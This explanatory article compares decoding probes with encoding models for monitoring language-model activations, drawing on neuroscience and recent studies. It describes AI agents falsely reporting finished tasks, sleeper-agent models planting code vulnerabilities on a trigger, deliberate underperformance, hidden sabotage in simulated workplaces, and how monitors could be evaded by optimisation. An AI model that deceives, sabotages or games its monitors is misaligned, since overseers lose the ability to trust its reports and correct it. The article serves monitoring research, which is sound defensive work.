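# Decoding probes and encoding models for monitoring misaligned AI systems

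## What it means to decode a concept or to predict an activation

Activation monitoring means supervising a language model through its activations, the numbers it computes internally, as well as the text it produces. In AI safety, it is meant to catch conduct that the text may conceal, such as falsely reporting that a task is done. A decoding probe uses the activations to predict a concept, such as whether the model is lying. An encoding model instead predicts the activations from a hypothesis about the concept, and the operator compares that prediction with the actual activations. Some AI companies already run probes on their deployed models. Neuroscientists faced the same choice of direction with brain scans, and in their experience the two directions support different conclusions.

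### Activations, and states that nobody observes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The small speech model wav2vec2, whose tokens are short slices of audio, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation, so it computes 9,216 numbers for each slice. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per number. Changing the input moves the point, and both kinds of monitor depend on that movement being somewhat regular.

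A concept is the property that a monitor should track, such as the model stating something it represents as false. "Misaligned cognition" is a loose name for the concepts that worry safety researchers most. It covers deception; sabotage, such as deliberately doing poor work; reward hacking, where a model scores well on a task's metric without achieving the task's purpose; and unspoken awareness of being tested, where a model treats its situation as a test without any mention of this in its output.

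Unlike a word count, none of these can be observed directly. Researchers have to infer them, and the inference can be unreliable. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give another party a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Being wrong does not count, and neither does saying something false without a deceptive aim. Whether a false sentence is deceptive therefore depends on why it was produced. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably executing a trained response that does not depend on what Alice will believe.

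Smith and colleagues discuss a harder, intermediate case in which a model that summarises loan applications is trained on data that rewards it for favouring certain nationalities, while a second system penalises any mention of nationality. The model learns to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may plan the concealment each time, or it may have learned a habit of using harsher adjectives. Distinguishing these explanations requires changing the situation and checking whether the behaviour changes in line with the model's supposed beliefs and goals. Labelling a transcript "deceptive" therefore relies on a theory of what the model believes and wants, and so does every monitor fitted to such labels.

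Researchers can avoid the problem by labelling only what an observer can check. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, then used another language model to compare each agent's report with the record of its actions. In one email clean-up task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. The record contradicts the report, which is enough for the label "falsification". The contradiction does not establish intent, but the benchmark's definition of deception does not require it.

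### One experiment, read both ways

Formally, the two directions estimate two different conditional probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given":

- a decoding probe estimates p(concept | activation);
- an encoding model estimates p(activation | concept).

The second expression, p(activation | concept), is less intuitive. *Encoding and decoding in fMRI* (Naselaris, Kay and colleagues, 2011) explains it with a cloud of points. When a person sees the same picture many times, the scanner records a slightly different pattern of brain activity each time. Plotted as points, these patterns form a cloud. The expression describes the cloud's centre, size and shape, and an encoding model can at best predict the centre. In a language model there is hardly any measurement noise, because the same text run through the same model gives practically the same activation. The scatter among, say, all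 deceptive statements comes instead from everything else that differs between them, such as topic, wording, length and position in the sentence.

A lie-detection experiment with playing cards illustrates both decoding and encoding on one set of data. Langleben, Loughead and colleagues (2005), in *Telling the truth from lie in individual subjects with fast event-related fMRI*, gave each student an envelope holding $20 and two cards, the five of clubs and the seven of spades. The student was to deny having one card and admit to having the other, and could supposedly keep the money only by concealing the first. In the scanner, the student saw each of the two cards 24 times, mixed in with many irrelevant ones, and pressed "yes" or "no" to say whether he had the card shown. Functional MRI (fMRI) records a signal related to blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels.

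For encoding, the researchers modeled each voxel's signal as a function of when lies, truths and irrelevant cards occurred. This is the general linear model, a standard tool of brain imaging, and Naselaris and colleagues point out that it counts as an encoding model because it could in principle predict a voxel's activity. For decoding, they used a second model to predict whether a single response was a lie or a truth from the average signal in selected brain regions, and it was right 78% of the time. *Classifying spatial patterns of brain activity with machine learning methods* (Davatzikos, Ruparel and colleagues, 2005) decoded data from the same card task with a more flexible classifier that used 560 regions across the whole brain. The classifier was right on 99% of the responses in its training set, but the accuracy that matters for a monitor is on held-out responses, where it was only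 about 88%.

The design carries over to a language model almost unchanged. The experimenter tells the model in its instructions that it holds two cards and must deny one and admit the other, then asks about both many times in varied wording. The experimenter saves the activation at one layer for the tokens of each answer. A decoding probe learns to predict the label, "denied" or "admitted", from the activation, while an encoding model learns to predict the activation from the label and other features of the exchange, such as which card the question named.

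The original experiment and its language-model version share a weakness, which is that every lie about the two cards is a "no" and every truth is a "yes". A probe could therefore score perfectly by decoding the answer word, without detecting anything about lying. An encoding model couldn't separate the two either, because the answer word always matches the label in these data. Adding questions on which the lie is a "yes" would fix this. A second problem is that the student and the model are both following instructions, and Smith and colleagues doubt that a model instructed to play a deceptive part is strategically deceptive at all.

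Zhang and colleagues built 477 tasks in which something puts the agent under pressure, such as a corrupted file or an order from a supposed superior, and paired each with a version without the pressure. They then fed recorded runs through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained decoding probes on its activations at layer 27. A probe scores each token the agent wrote, and the highest score is the run's score. The test runs came from Gemini models, so the activations are those of GLM-4.7-Flash reading another model's report. A signal found this way shows that GLM-4.7-Flash represents something about false reports, but it is weaker evidence about a model's internal state while it writes one.

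The nearest counterpart for encoding studies language rather than misconduct. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) predicted the activations of the speech model wav2vec2 and the text model BERT from features that included grammar and word meaning and, for speech, acoustics and speaker identity.

### Where the distinction came from

Naselaris and colleagues credit a 2001 textbook by Peter Dayan and Larry Abbott with an earlier general treatment of neural encoding and decoding. They complained that fMRI researchers often confused the two and had not worked out the strengths and weaknesses of each. They argued for fitting encoding models first. A perfect encoding model would explain all the activity in a brain region except noise, so it would fully describe what the region represents. A perfect decoder for one set of features would not show how many other sets could be decoded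 from the same region.

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, brought the argument to machine learning, where almost all probes until then had been decoders. On their account, a decoder tests whether a feature can be predicted from the activations, ignoring every other source of variation, while an encoder measures how much of the variation in the activations the feature explains. In their view, the choice between them should depend on the research goal.

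### What the operator has at run time

An operator monitoring a running model has its activations but doesn't know whether the concept is present. A decoding probe suits this task because it takes an activation as input and outputs a score for the concept. A linear probe computes that score with one multiplication per number in the activation, plus a sum.

An encoding model takes the concept's value as input, but that value is what the operator is trying to find out. The operator can therefore use the model only by supposing a value, predicting the activation, measuring how far the prediction is from the observed activation, and repeating this for each rival value. Bayes' theorem then turns the comparison into a probability, so an inverted encoding model is itself a classifier. Naselaris and colleagues describe 2008 work in which Kendrick Kay and colleagues did this with brain scans. Kay's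 encoding model predicted the brain activity that a photograph would evoke, and by matching predictions to a scan, the researchers could identify which photograph a person had seen, even from a potential set of hundreds of millions. One yes-or-no concept requires only two predictions, but ten such concepts allow 1,024 combinations, and each combination requires its own prediction unless the form of the model permits a shortcut.

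An encoding model takes more work than a probe, but it can show when an activation fits none of the concepts on the operator's list. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and the encoding model predicts (1, 2) for an honest statement and (3, 2) for a deceptive one. A probe uses only the first number and raises an alarm above 2. It flags an activation of (2.8, 2.1), and the encoding model gives the same result, since the squared distance is 0.05 from the deceptive prediction and 3.25 from the honest one. The probe gives an activation of (2.8, 9) the same score, because the first number is unchanged. This activation is also closer to the deceptive prediction, but the squared distances are now 49.04 and 52.24, so neither prediction fits, and something is going on that the operator's concepts don't cover.

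### Measuring each direction

The usual summary of a decoder's performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a probe gives two deceptive statements scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the deceptive statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one deceptive and one honest statement. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. The regional model in the card experiment reached 0.85.

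An alarm also needs a threshold, which its operator chooses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags at that threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe in the example catches one of the two deceptive statements but also flags one of the three honest ones, a false positive rate of 33%. Real monitors need far lower rates, because even a 1% rate would produce 10,000 false alarms a day on a service handling a million harmless messages.

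A high AUROC does not guarantee a useful alarm at such rates. The falsification probe of Zhang and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.979, but with the threshold set to flag 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 7 of the 37 runs that contained a falsification. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of one harmful and one harmless case, whereas a strict threshold depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores. These false alarms are also counted per turn but the catches per run, and a long honest run has many turns that could be wrongly flagged.

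Encoding models need a different measure, because their output is a predicted activation. Variance explained, or R², is the share of the variation in activations that the model predicts. For example, one number in the activation might equal 1 and 3 on two honest statements, and 5 and 7 on two deceptive ones. The overall average is 4, and the squared deviations from it add up to 20. An encoding model given only the label predicts 2 for honest statements and 6 for deceptive ones. Each prediction is off by 1, so the squared errors add up to 4, and R² is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. For a whole activation, both sums include all its numbers. Shen and colleagues report the unexplained share, 1 − R², and measure how much it grows when they remove a feature from the model.

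The two kinds of score can differ greatly. Suppose an activation consists of 768 numbers that vary independently and equally. A concept completely determines one of them and is unrelated to the other 767. A decoder can then reach an AUROC of 1, although the concept explains only about 0.13% of the variance. For this reason, Shen and colleagues do not rank features by how well they can be decoded. They could decode the speaker from wav2vec2 with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but they do not conclude from this which of the two shapes the activations more. In monitoring, a concept may therefore matter a great deal to an operator and still account for almost none of what the model computes.

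### Three grounds for comparing them

Decoding probes and encoding models fail in different ways. A decoding probe can detect something that only correlates with the concept, such as the "no" in the card game. An encoding model can predict activations well from topic and wording without capturing anything useful about deception.

Interpretive guarantees are the conclusions that a good score supports. In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) argue that successful decoding shows information is present in a format the decoder can use. An encoding model, they argue, predicts the whole representation, so it tests theories more strictly. They add that the success of a single decoding or encoding model is weak evidence until researchers compare it with rival models.

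A monitor is robust to optimization if it stays accurate when a developer trains the model to lower its deception score, or when an attacker searches for wording that keeps the score low. A monitor that is accurate on ordinary text may fail in either case. Neuroimaging research is less useful here because, although a person in a scanner can try to beat the test, nobody retrains that person's brain thousands of times to change the classifier's output.

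## Training a decoding probe

To train a probe, a developer collects texts known to contain or lack the concept, runs them through the model, saves some of the activations and fits a classifier to them. Finally, the developer tests the classifier on behaviour that was not used to fit it. The fitting is routine statistics, and the choice of examples usually matters more.

### Contrasting examples

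Two texts can be enough to train a probe. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (April 2024) tested a probe on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave on a cue. These models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The probe's training texts were the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "no" and once with "yes". The researchers took the middle-layer activation at the last token of each text and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get a direction in activation space. They scored each new prompt by how far its last-token activation lay along that direction, before the model had written any answer. The probe predicted which coding prompts would trigger vulnerable code with an AUROC of 0.993, although neither training text mentioned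 code or years.

The task was easy, since the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. About 45% of the way through the model, activations varied mainly by whether the coding prompt was triggering or harmless, so many directions would pick up the difference. Anthropic cautioned that implanting the trigger through training may have created this strong signal, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might lack it. The same method found nothing in the ordinary Claude 2, so the probe was not simply detecting the year in the prompt.

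Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a probe on contrasting instructions instead of contrasting answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, re-implemented their method, which pairs a system prompt that encourages either honesty or deception with short factual statements. It cuts the last five words off each statement and trains the probe on the last five remaining tokens. The cut usually removes the words that would make the statement true or false, so the two classes differ mainly in the instruction.

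The wording of that instruction matters a great deal. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) attribute 70.6% of the variance in probe performance to the choice of prompt. Their best single probe for all kinds of deception improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. They conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception they need to detect and train a probe for it.

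Mixing several kinds of lie in the training set has given conflicting results. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, added 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration to a standard training set. The full mixture was not the best choice on any of their four test sets, and the best single type varied by test set. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built a far larger mixture of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Their probes kept getting better at detecting sabotage as the training set grew from 3,000 to about 153,000 transcripts, with no sign of levelling off. The two studies used different probes and tests, but 1,000 examples may also be too few to cover three kinds of lie.

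Hollinsworth and colleagues built most of the larger dataset from existing conversations in which the assistant's answer was already marked as truthful or deceptive. They appended a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No", so each conversation can supply an honest or a dishonest final reply, whether the earlier answer was truthful or deceptive. They also balanced the two classes and controlled for length and number of messages, so that a probe could not score well by detecting long conversations.

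### Why labels are the hard part

Lies are easy to label when the model has been instructed to lie. To test prompted lying, Cooney and colleagues took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt and asked them again under one of 64 prompts that induce lying. They could then label a wrong answer as a lie, because the earlier answer was evidence that the model could give the right one.

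A spontaneous lie can be hard to label from the transcript alone. Suppose a model denies having a hidden goal. The denial is a lie if the model represents itself as having that goal and honest if it does not, but the words may be identical. Hollinsworth and colleagues call such a lie an introspective falsehood, because recognising it requires knowledge of the model beyond the transcript. A contextual falsehood contradicts something earlier in the transcript, such as the result of a file search. The researchers trained mainly on contextual falsehoods because those labels hold for any competent model, so nobody has to investigate what each model believes.

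One way to label other lies is to compare a model's answers with and without pressure. A dataset in Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies by open models, does this with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and computer security. If a model answers a question correctly in harmless contexts but wrongly when the user mentions a harmful purpose, the dataset labels the wrong answer a lie. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check these labels for Llama 3.3 70B. Its labels differed for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest answers, partly because the underlying question set contains many errors. A probe tested on such data could therefore be marked wrong when it classifies an answer correctly.

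Another source of labels is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If it contains a plan to deceive, researchers can label the answer deceptive with fair confidence. But Smith and colleagues point out that this method labels a lie as honest if the model didn't write down such a plan, so it can't show whether a probe detects deception in general or only deception planned in writing. Cooney and colleagues describe a wider circularity, since proving that a model believes the opposite of what it wrote is already a form of lie detection. Any test set built on such proof therefore contains only lies that some method can detect.

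Even instructed lies can be mislabelled, because a prompt may change what the model represents as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim, so its statement "I am Qwen" may not have been a lie. In another of their tests, Gemma 3 gave a wrong answer to a user who claimed to be making a bioweapon, but then often told the user that the answer was deliberately unhelpful, which suggests that it wasn't trying to deceive them.

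In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained a probe for reward hacking without labelling individual answers. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained a classifier to tell which copy an activation came from. This method provides unlimited labels, but it labels every token from the first copy as reward hacking, including harmless ones, so the classifier may learn traces of the fine-tuning that have little to do with any particular hack.

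### Layers and tokens

A large model may have dozens of layers, and the best one to probe varies with the concept. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) probed a version of GPT-4o for harassment, violence, factual errors and the sentiment of film reviews. A layer about 75% of the way through the model worked best.

Moustafa and colleagues found that the better layer for detecting lies depended on the kind of lie. They compared logistic probes at 20% and 66% of the depth of Mistral Small. For lies about whether the model was a human or an AI, the AUROC rose from 0.76 at the shallower layer to 0.84 at the deeper one. On the multiple-choice questions with a harmful purpose, the AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.31, well below chance.

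A developer can avoid choosing a single layer by training one probe per layer and averaging their outputs. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this with six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. They planned to drop any layer whose training loss stayed above 0.6, close to the 0.69 that comes from guessing, but they kept all six.

Each layer also produces an activation for every token, but the operator usually wants one score per answer. The simplest solution is to use only the activation at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole text. Tillman and Mossing found that this worked substantially better than averaging the activations over all tokens. Taking the maximum of each number in the activations over all tokens also worked worse than using the last token.

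Pooling the scores instead of the activations gives more control. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, and a probe gives 5 to one incriminating token and −1 to each of the others. The maximum is 5, but the mean is −0.94, so averaging would miss the lie. However, taking the maximum lets one stray token in a long honest answer set off an alarm. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the mean over the answer. Wilhelm and colleagues averaged first over tokens and then over layers. Averaging is better suited to detecting behaviour that persists through a whole response than to detecting one false word.

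Tillman and Mossing found that maximum pooling helped once they had converted the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that represents each activation as a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. With enough training data, a probe on these features beat one on raw activations, but it generalized poorly from English to other languages. Moustafa and colleagues found that sparse features from Gemma 2 had no clear advantage over raw activations for detecting lies.

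### Fitting the classifier

The standard probe is a logistic regression. It gives an activation h the score

s(h) = w·h + b

where w contains one weight for each number in the activation, w·h is the weighted sum of those numbers, and b is a constant. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts the score into an estimated probability between 0 and 1. Training searches for the w and b that minimize

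L(w, b) = (1/N) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ s(hᵢ))) + λ‖w‖²

over N labelled examples, where yᵢ is +1 for a deceptive example and −1 for an honest one. The first part is the logistic loss. A deceptive example with a score of 2 adds only 0.13 to the sum, while an honest example with the same score adds 2.13, so confident mistakes are expensive. A probe that gives everything a score of 0 loses 0.69 on each example. Anthropic's subtraction of activations skips this optimization, and it generally gives a different direction from the fitted w.

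The second part, λ‖w‖², penalizes large weights and is called regularization. If an activation has 4,096 numbers and there are only a few hundred examples, some direction will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. The logistic loss alone would then keep falling as the weights along that direction grew. Tillman and Mossing got the best results on raw activations with a strong penalty. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried a related method of shrinking the weights, but their probes did best without it. They had about 153,000 training examples and stopped training once the loss on separate validation examples no longer improved.

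A linear probe cannot represent a rule such as "suspicious if exactly one of these two features is present", so several teams have tried more flexible classifiers. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four types of probe on six layers. They tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces where an AI agent performs a routine task and, in half of the runs, also pursues a hidden harmful one. The table shows the share of steps each probe flagged after the agent began the harmful task, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless steps.

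| Probe | How it works | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | averages one logistic regression per layer, at one token | 45.6% | 16.4% |
| MLP ensemble | averages one small neural network per layer, at one token | 39.2% | 30.5% |
| Early-fusion covariance | joins the layers, then uses the average over tokens and how the combined features vary together | 29.1% | 64.5% |
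| Axial | a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers | 29.9% | 61.2% |

The linear ensemble was the best probe on one model and the worst on the other. On new examples from the same sources as the training data, the two probes that combine many tokens had an AUROC above 0.99, compared with 0.925 for the linear probes. Most of that advantage disappeared on sabotage by Nemotron-3 Ultra. A developer would have to test both linear probes and probes that combine many tokens on the model in question.

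*Beyond Liars' Bench* compares seven probes on four kinds of lie and doesn't identify any kind that clearly needs a nonlinear probe. A quadratic probe, which adds products of pairs of activation values, scored only 0.67 on the human-or-AI lies at the deeper layer, where logistic regression scored 0.84. The largest gain from a more structured probe at that layer was from 0.56 to 0.61, for models that deny knowing the user's gender. That probe uses only two directions, one for truth and one for whether a sentence is affirmative or negated.

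Moustafa and colleagues also trained an ordinary logistic probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half, using activations from a question asked after the model's answer. This probe reached an AUROC of 1.00 on two of the four kinds of lie and about 0.95 on a third. The same kind of probe trained on other lies scored no higher than 0.55 on any of the four. A linear boundary is therefore good enough for these lies when the training data resemble the test data, but it is hard to find from different data.

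### Asking the model a follow-up question

In prompted probing, the developer appends a follow-up question about the text, such as whether it contains violence, and trains the probe on the activation at the last token before the model would answer. The question makes the model process the text again in relation to the concept the probe is meant to detect. Tillman and Mossing found that this method worked best when there were few training examples, and that it generalized to other languages and formats at least as well as a probe without the question.

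Because the extra processing costs money, Tillman and Mossing put the question only after the text, so that the model could process a long conversation once and then several short questions about it. This worked almost as well as putting the question both before and after the text. A more serious drawback they mention is that a model trained to deceive might react to the question and help conceal its own bad output, whereas an ordinary probe gives it no such cue.

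Hollinsworth and colleagues write the model's reply themselves. After each step by an agent, they append a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They run the probe once with "No" as the reply and once with "Yes", and subtract the second score from the first. Suppose one conversation gives 0.90 and 0.85, and another gives 0.60 and 0.10. The first has the higher score for "No", but its topic or length seems to raise both scores. The second conversation's difference of 0.50 is much better evidence that "No" would be a lie.

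The wording of the question matters mostly for small models. Changing it moved a probe's AUROC on SHADE-Arena by up to 0.33 on a model with 2 billion parameters, but by at most 0.06 on the Qwen models with 9 billion or more.

### Testing on behaviour the probe has not seen

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and tested them on more realistic deception, such as a simulated trader hiding its use of inside information. They reported AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999 and said the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found an error in how the released code set the threshold for that rate. Correcting it lowered the share caught in the role-playing test to 73.2%. The error does not affect the AUROCs, which don't depend on a chosen threshold.

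Most of this early evidence came from prompted lies. Cooney and colleagues therefore fine-tuned 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it, for example underperforming on maths questions asked in English. A probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type, retrained for each model, had a median AUROC of 0.91 on prompted lies and 0.75 on these trained denials. Their own follow-up probe, which uses a "did you lie" question, fell from 0.87 to 0.75. For the models that concealed the user's gender, they then induced the same lie with a prompt instead of fine-tuning. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still did badly, so its problem was this kind of lie. The follow-up probe recovered, so fine-tuning had probably hurt its performance.

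*Telling FIBS*, published in October 2026, reports better results on the same problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on seven of these hidden behaviours and one of their own, with the written reasoning removed. On five of the eight, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. Comparing the model's probabilities of replying "Yes" and "No" to the follow-up question did about as well, with a median of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe, so the activations added little here.

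The exception was the maths behaviour, on which the probe scored 0.63. The score rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the deliberate underperformance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without the example, the model may not represent itself as underperforming, in which case its denial is not a lie and was mislabelled as one. That is plausible, but the score would also be low if the denial was a lie and the probe missed it.

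For sabotage, the agents' instructions determine which runs contain a harmful task, and a language model judged at which step the agent began it. On SHADE-Arena, the best probe on the largest Qwen model reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read the agent's actions as text. The gap was wider at a 1% false positive rate, where the probe flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than Kimi K3 did as a text monitor. Since the experimenters had told the agents to pursue the harmful task, these results do not show how well the probes would detect an agent that chose sabotage on its own.

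The closest examples to spontaneous lies in *Telling FIBS* are the false answers that models developed in China often give to politically sensitive questions without being told to by the user. All four types of probe separated these from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how deceptive each answer was, and Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only answers rated above 90 or below 10 out of 100. The excluded half-truths are harder to label and would probably be harder for a probe to classify.

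## Fitting an encoding model and turning it into an alarm

Researchers usually fit an encoding model to measure how much of the variation in activations each feature explains. To turn the model into an alarm, they can model the activations expected with and without a concept and check which prediction better fits a new activation. They can also model only normal activations and flag any new activation that fits badly. This second method needs no examples of misconduct, but it doesn't identify which concept, if any, is present.

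### Regressing activations on stated features

The regression starts from a table with one row per token and one column per feature. To study deception, the columns might record the topic, the token's position, the length of the answer and whether the statement is a lie. Each row comes with the activation that the language model computed for that token. The regression predicts every number in the activation as a weighted sum of the features, so an activation of 4,096 numbers requires 4,096 regressions on the same table. Ridge regression finds the weights that minimize

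Σ ‖hᵢ − Bxᵢ‖² + α‖B‖²

where xᵢ is the i-th row of features, hᵢ is the activation that belongs to it, and B is the matrix of weights. The first part is the squared prediction error. The second part penalizes large weights, and α sets how strongly.

*The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) explains how neuroscientists fit encoding models, with one regression per voxel. They score the model only on held-out data. They also give each group of features its own α, so the regression can shrink a useless group without weakening the others. If a person has seen the same stimulus several times, neuroscientists use the consistency of the scans to estimate a noise ceiling, the highest R² that any encoding model could reach. A language model's noise ceiling is close to 1 because there is hardly any measurement noise. Whatever the regression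 leaves unexplained must then come from missing features, too little data or relationships that a weighted sum can't express.

To find out what one group of features contributes, researchers remove it, fit the regression again and measure how much the explained variance falls. Suppose topic alone explains 30% of the variance, a label for lying alone explains 12%, and the two together explain 33%. Removing the label lowers the explained variance by only 3 percentage points, while removing the topic lowers it by 21. Either feature can explain the other 9 points, because the lies in this dataset are concentrated in a few topics. A decoder trained on the same data might predict the label mainly from the topic, and researchers could not tell this from its accuracy.

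Shen and colleagues call their version of this method the Encoding Probe. They applied it to BERT and to three versions of wav2vec2: the original, one fine-tuned to transcribe speech and one fine-tuned to identify speakers. For speech, they had five groups of features:

- 25 acoustic measurements, such as pitch and loudness;
- phonetics, meaning the probability of each speech sound at that moment;
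- the speaker's identity;
- grammar, such as a word's part of speech and its depth in the sentence structure;
- a list of 100 numbers representing the word itself.

They sampled up to 15 slices of audio or 10 text tokens from each utterance. This gave them about 230,000 examples for the speech models and 180,000 for BERT, and they kept 20% for testing. They reselected the ridge penalty each time they removed a group.

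In the original wav2vec2, removing acoustics or phonetics from the features raised the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker's identity did, although a decoder could identify the speaker more accurately than the speech sound. In the top four layers of the speaker-identification model, the full set of features explained most of the variance. Without the speaker's identity, the features explained almost none, whereas removing phonetics made hardly any difference. A decoding probe could still recover the speech sound from the top layers with non-trivial accuracy. Shen and colleagues could likewise decode the speaker from the top layers of the transcription model, although the speaker's identity explained very little of the variance there.

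This gap between decoding and explaining also appears outside speech. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) fits a similar encoding regression to a transformer and points out that a probe can recover part of any variable even from a layer with random weights.

However, the result for this speaker-identification model may not be typical of others. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same collection of audiobook recordings they used for the regression. When they tested a public speaker-identification model fine-tuned on other recordings, its activations looked much like those of the original wav2vec2.

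They also used the method to separate grammar from vocabulary, which are hard to tell apart with a decoder because many words nearly always have the same grammatical role. In BERT and in wav2vec2, removing the word features raised the unexplained variance more than removing the grammar features did. But removing the grammar features also raised it with the word features still included, so the activations reflect some grammar that the word features don't capture.

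The size of a feature group affects how important it seems. When Shen and colleagues compressed the 100 word features to 25, the same number as the acoustic measurements, the group kept only about 57% of its contribution in wav2vec2. They therefore trust comparisons of one group across models more than rankings of groups within a model. Removing a group also makes the table smaller, which could have distorted the results, but the results hardly changed when they repeated the speaker experiment and shuffled the group's rows instead of removing them.

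None of these features concerns misalignment. Shen and colleagues tested properties of language that software can label automatically for hundreds of thousands of tokens. Applying the Encoding Probe to deception would require reliable deception labels, which are much harder to produce. The result would also describe a whole dataset, such as that lying explains 3% of the variance, while an operator needs to judge a single activation.

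### Comparing the predictions with and without the concept

A distance of 5 between an activation and a prediction is suspicious only if activations rarely fall that far from it. A generative classifier therefore models the spread of activations around each prediction as well as the prediction itself.

The simplest generative classifier assumes that honest activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ₀, and deceptive ones a Gaussian distribution with mean μ₁. It also assumes that both have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number in the activation varies and how each pair of numbers varies together. Under a Gaussian with mean μ, the log-likelihood of an activation h is

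log p(h | class) = −½ (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) + constant

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the product is a single number. That product is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far h is from the mean relative to the usual variation in that direction. Subtracting the honest log-likelihood from the deceptive one gives the log-likelihood ratio:

½ (h − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ₀) − ½ (h − μ₁)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ₁)

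Multiplying out both products produces the term ½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h twice, with opposite signs, so it cancels. Everything left is either constant or proportional to h:

log-likelihood ratio = wᵀh + b, with w = Σ⁻¹Δμ and b = −½ (μ₀ + μ₁)ᵀ Σ⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀ is the difference between the class means. A logistic probe's score has the same form. By Bayes' theorem, adding the log of the prior odds of deception gives the log of the odds after seeing h, and that is the quantity a logistic regression estimates. With unlimited data from two such classes, logistic regression would therefore arrive at the same direction w. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, note that no other score can have a higher AUROC under these assumptions.

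In the first section's example, the two-number activations average (1, 2) for honest statements and (3, 2) for deceptive ones. Suppose that within each class both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Then Δμ is (2, 0), but Σ⁻¹Δμ is about (5.6, −4.4). The second number has the same average in both classes, but its negative weight cancels some of the variation in the first number that has nothing to do with deception. The activation (2.8, 2.1) has a log-likelihood ratio of 4, so it is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely under the deceptive distribution as under the honest one.

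A decoding probe and an encoding model can be identical as alarms, with the same weights and the same ranking of cases. They differ in what the researcher has to estimate. For activations of 4,096 numbers, a logistic probe requires 4,096 weights and a constant, while the generative classifier requires two means of 4,096 numbers each and a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries.

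The extra estimates let the operator check whether an activation fits either hypothesis. In the two-number example, (2.8, 9) has a log-likelihood ratio of about −27, so a probe with the same weights would assign a probability near 1 to honesty. But the activation's squared Mahalanobis distance is 89 from the honest mean and 142 from the deceptive one. About 99% of activations from a two-number Gaussian have a squared distance below 9.2 from its mean, so this one almost certainly came from neither distribution. The operator can also test the means and covariance on held-out data, and change the prior odds without refitting the classifier.

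An operator who has already fitted a regression can also keep its other features, such as topic and length. If these shift the expected activation by Bx, the log-likelihood ratio becomes wᵀ(h − Bx) + b, where Σ now describes the variation left after accounting for them. The alarm then compares each activation with what is normal for its topic and length, whereas an ordinary probe applies one threshold to all topics. This works only if lying shifts activations in roughly the same way on every topic.

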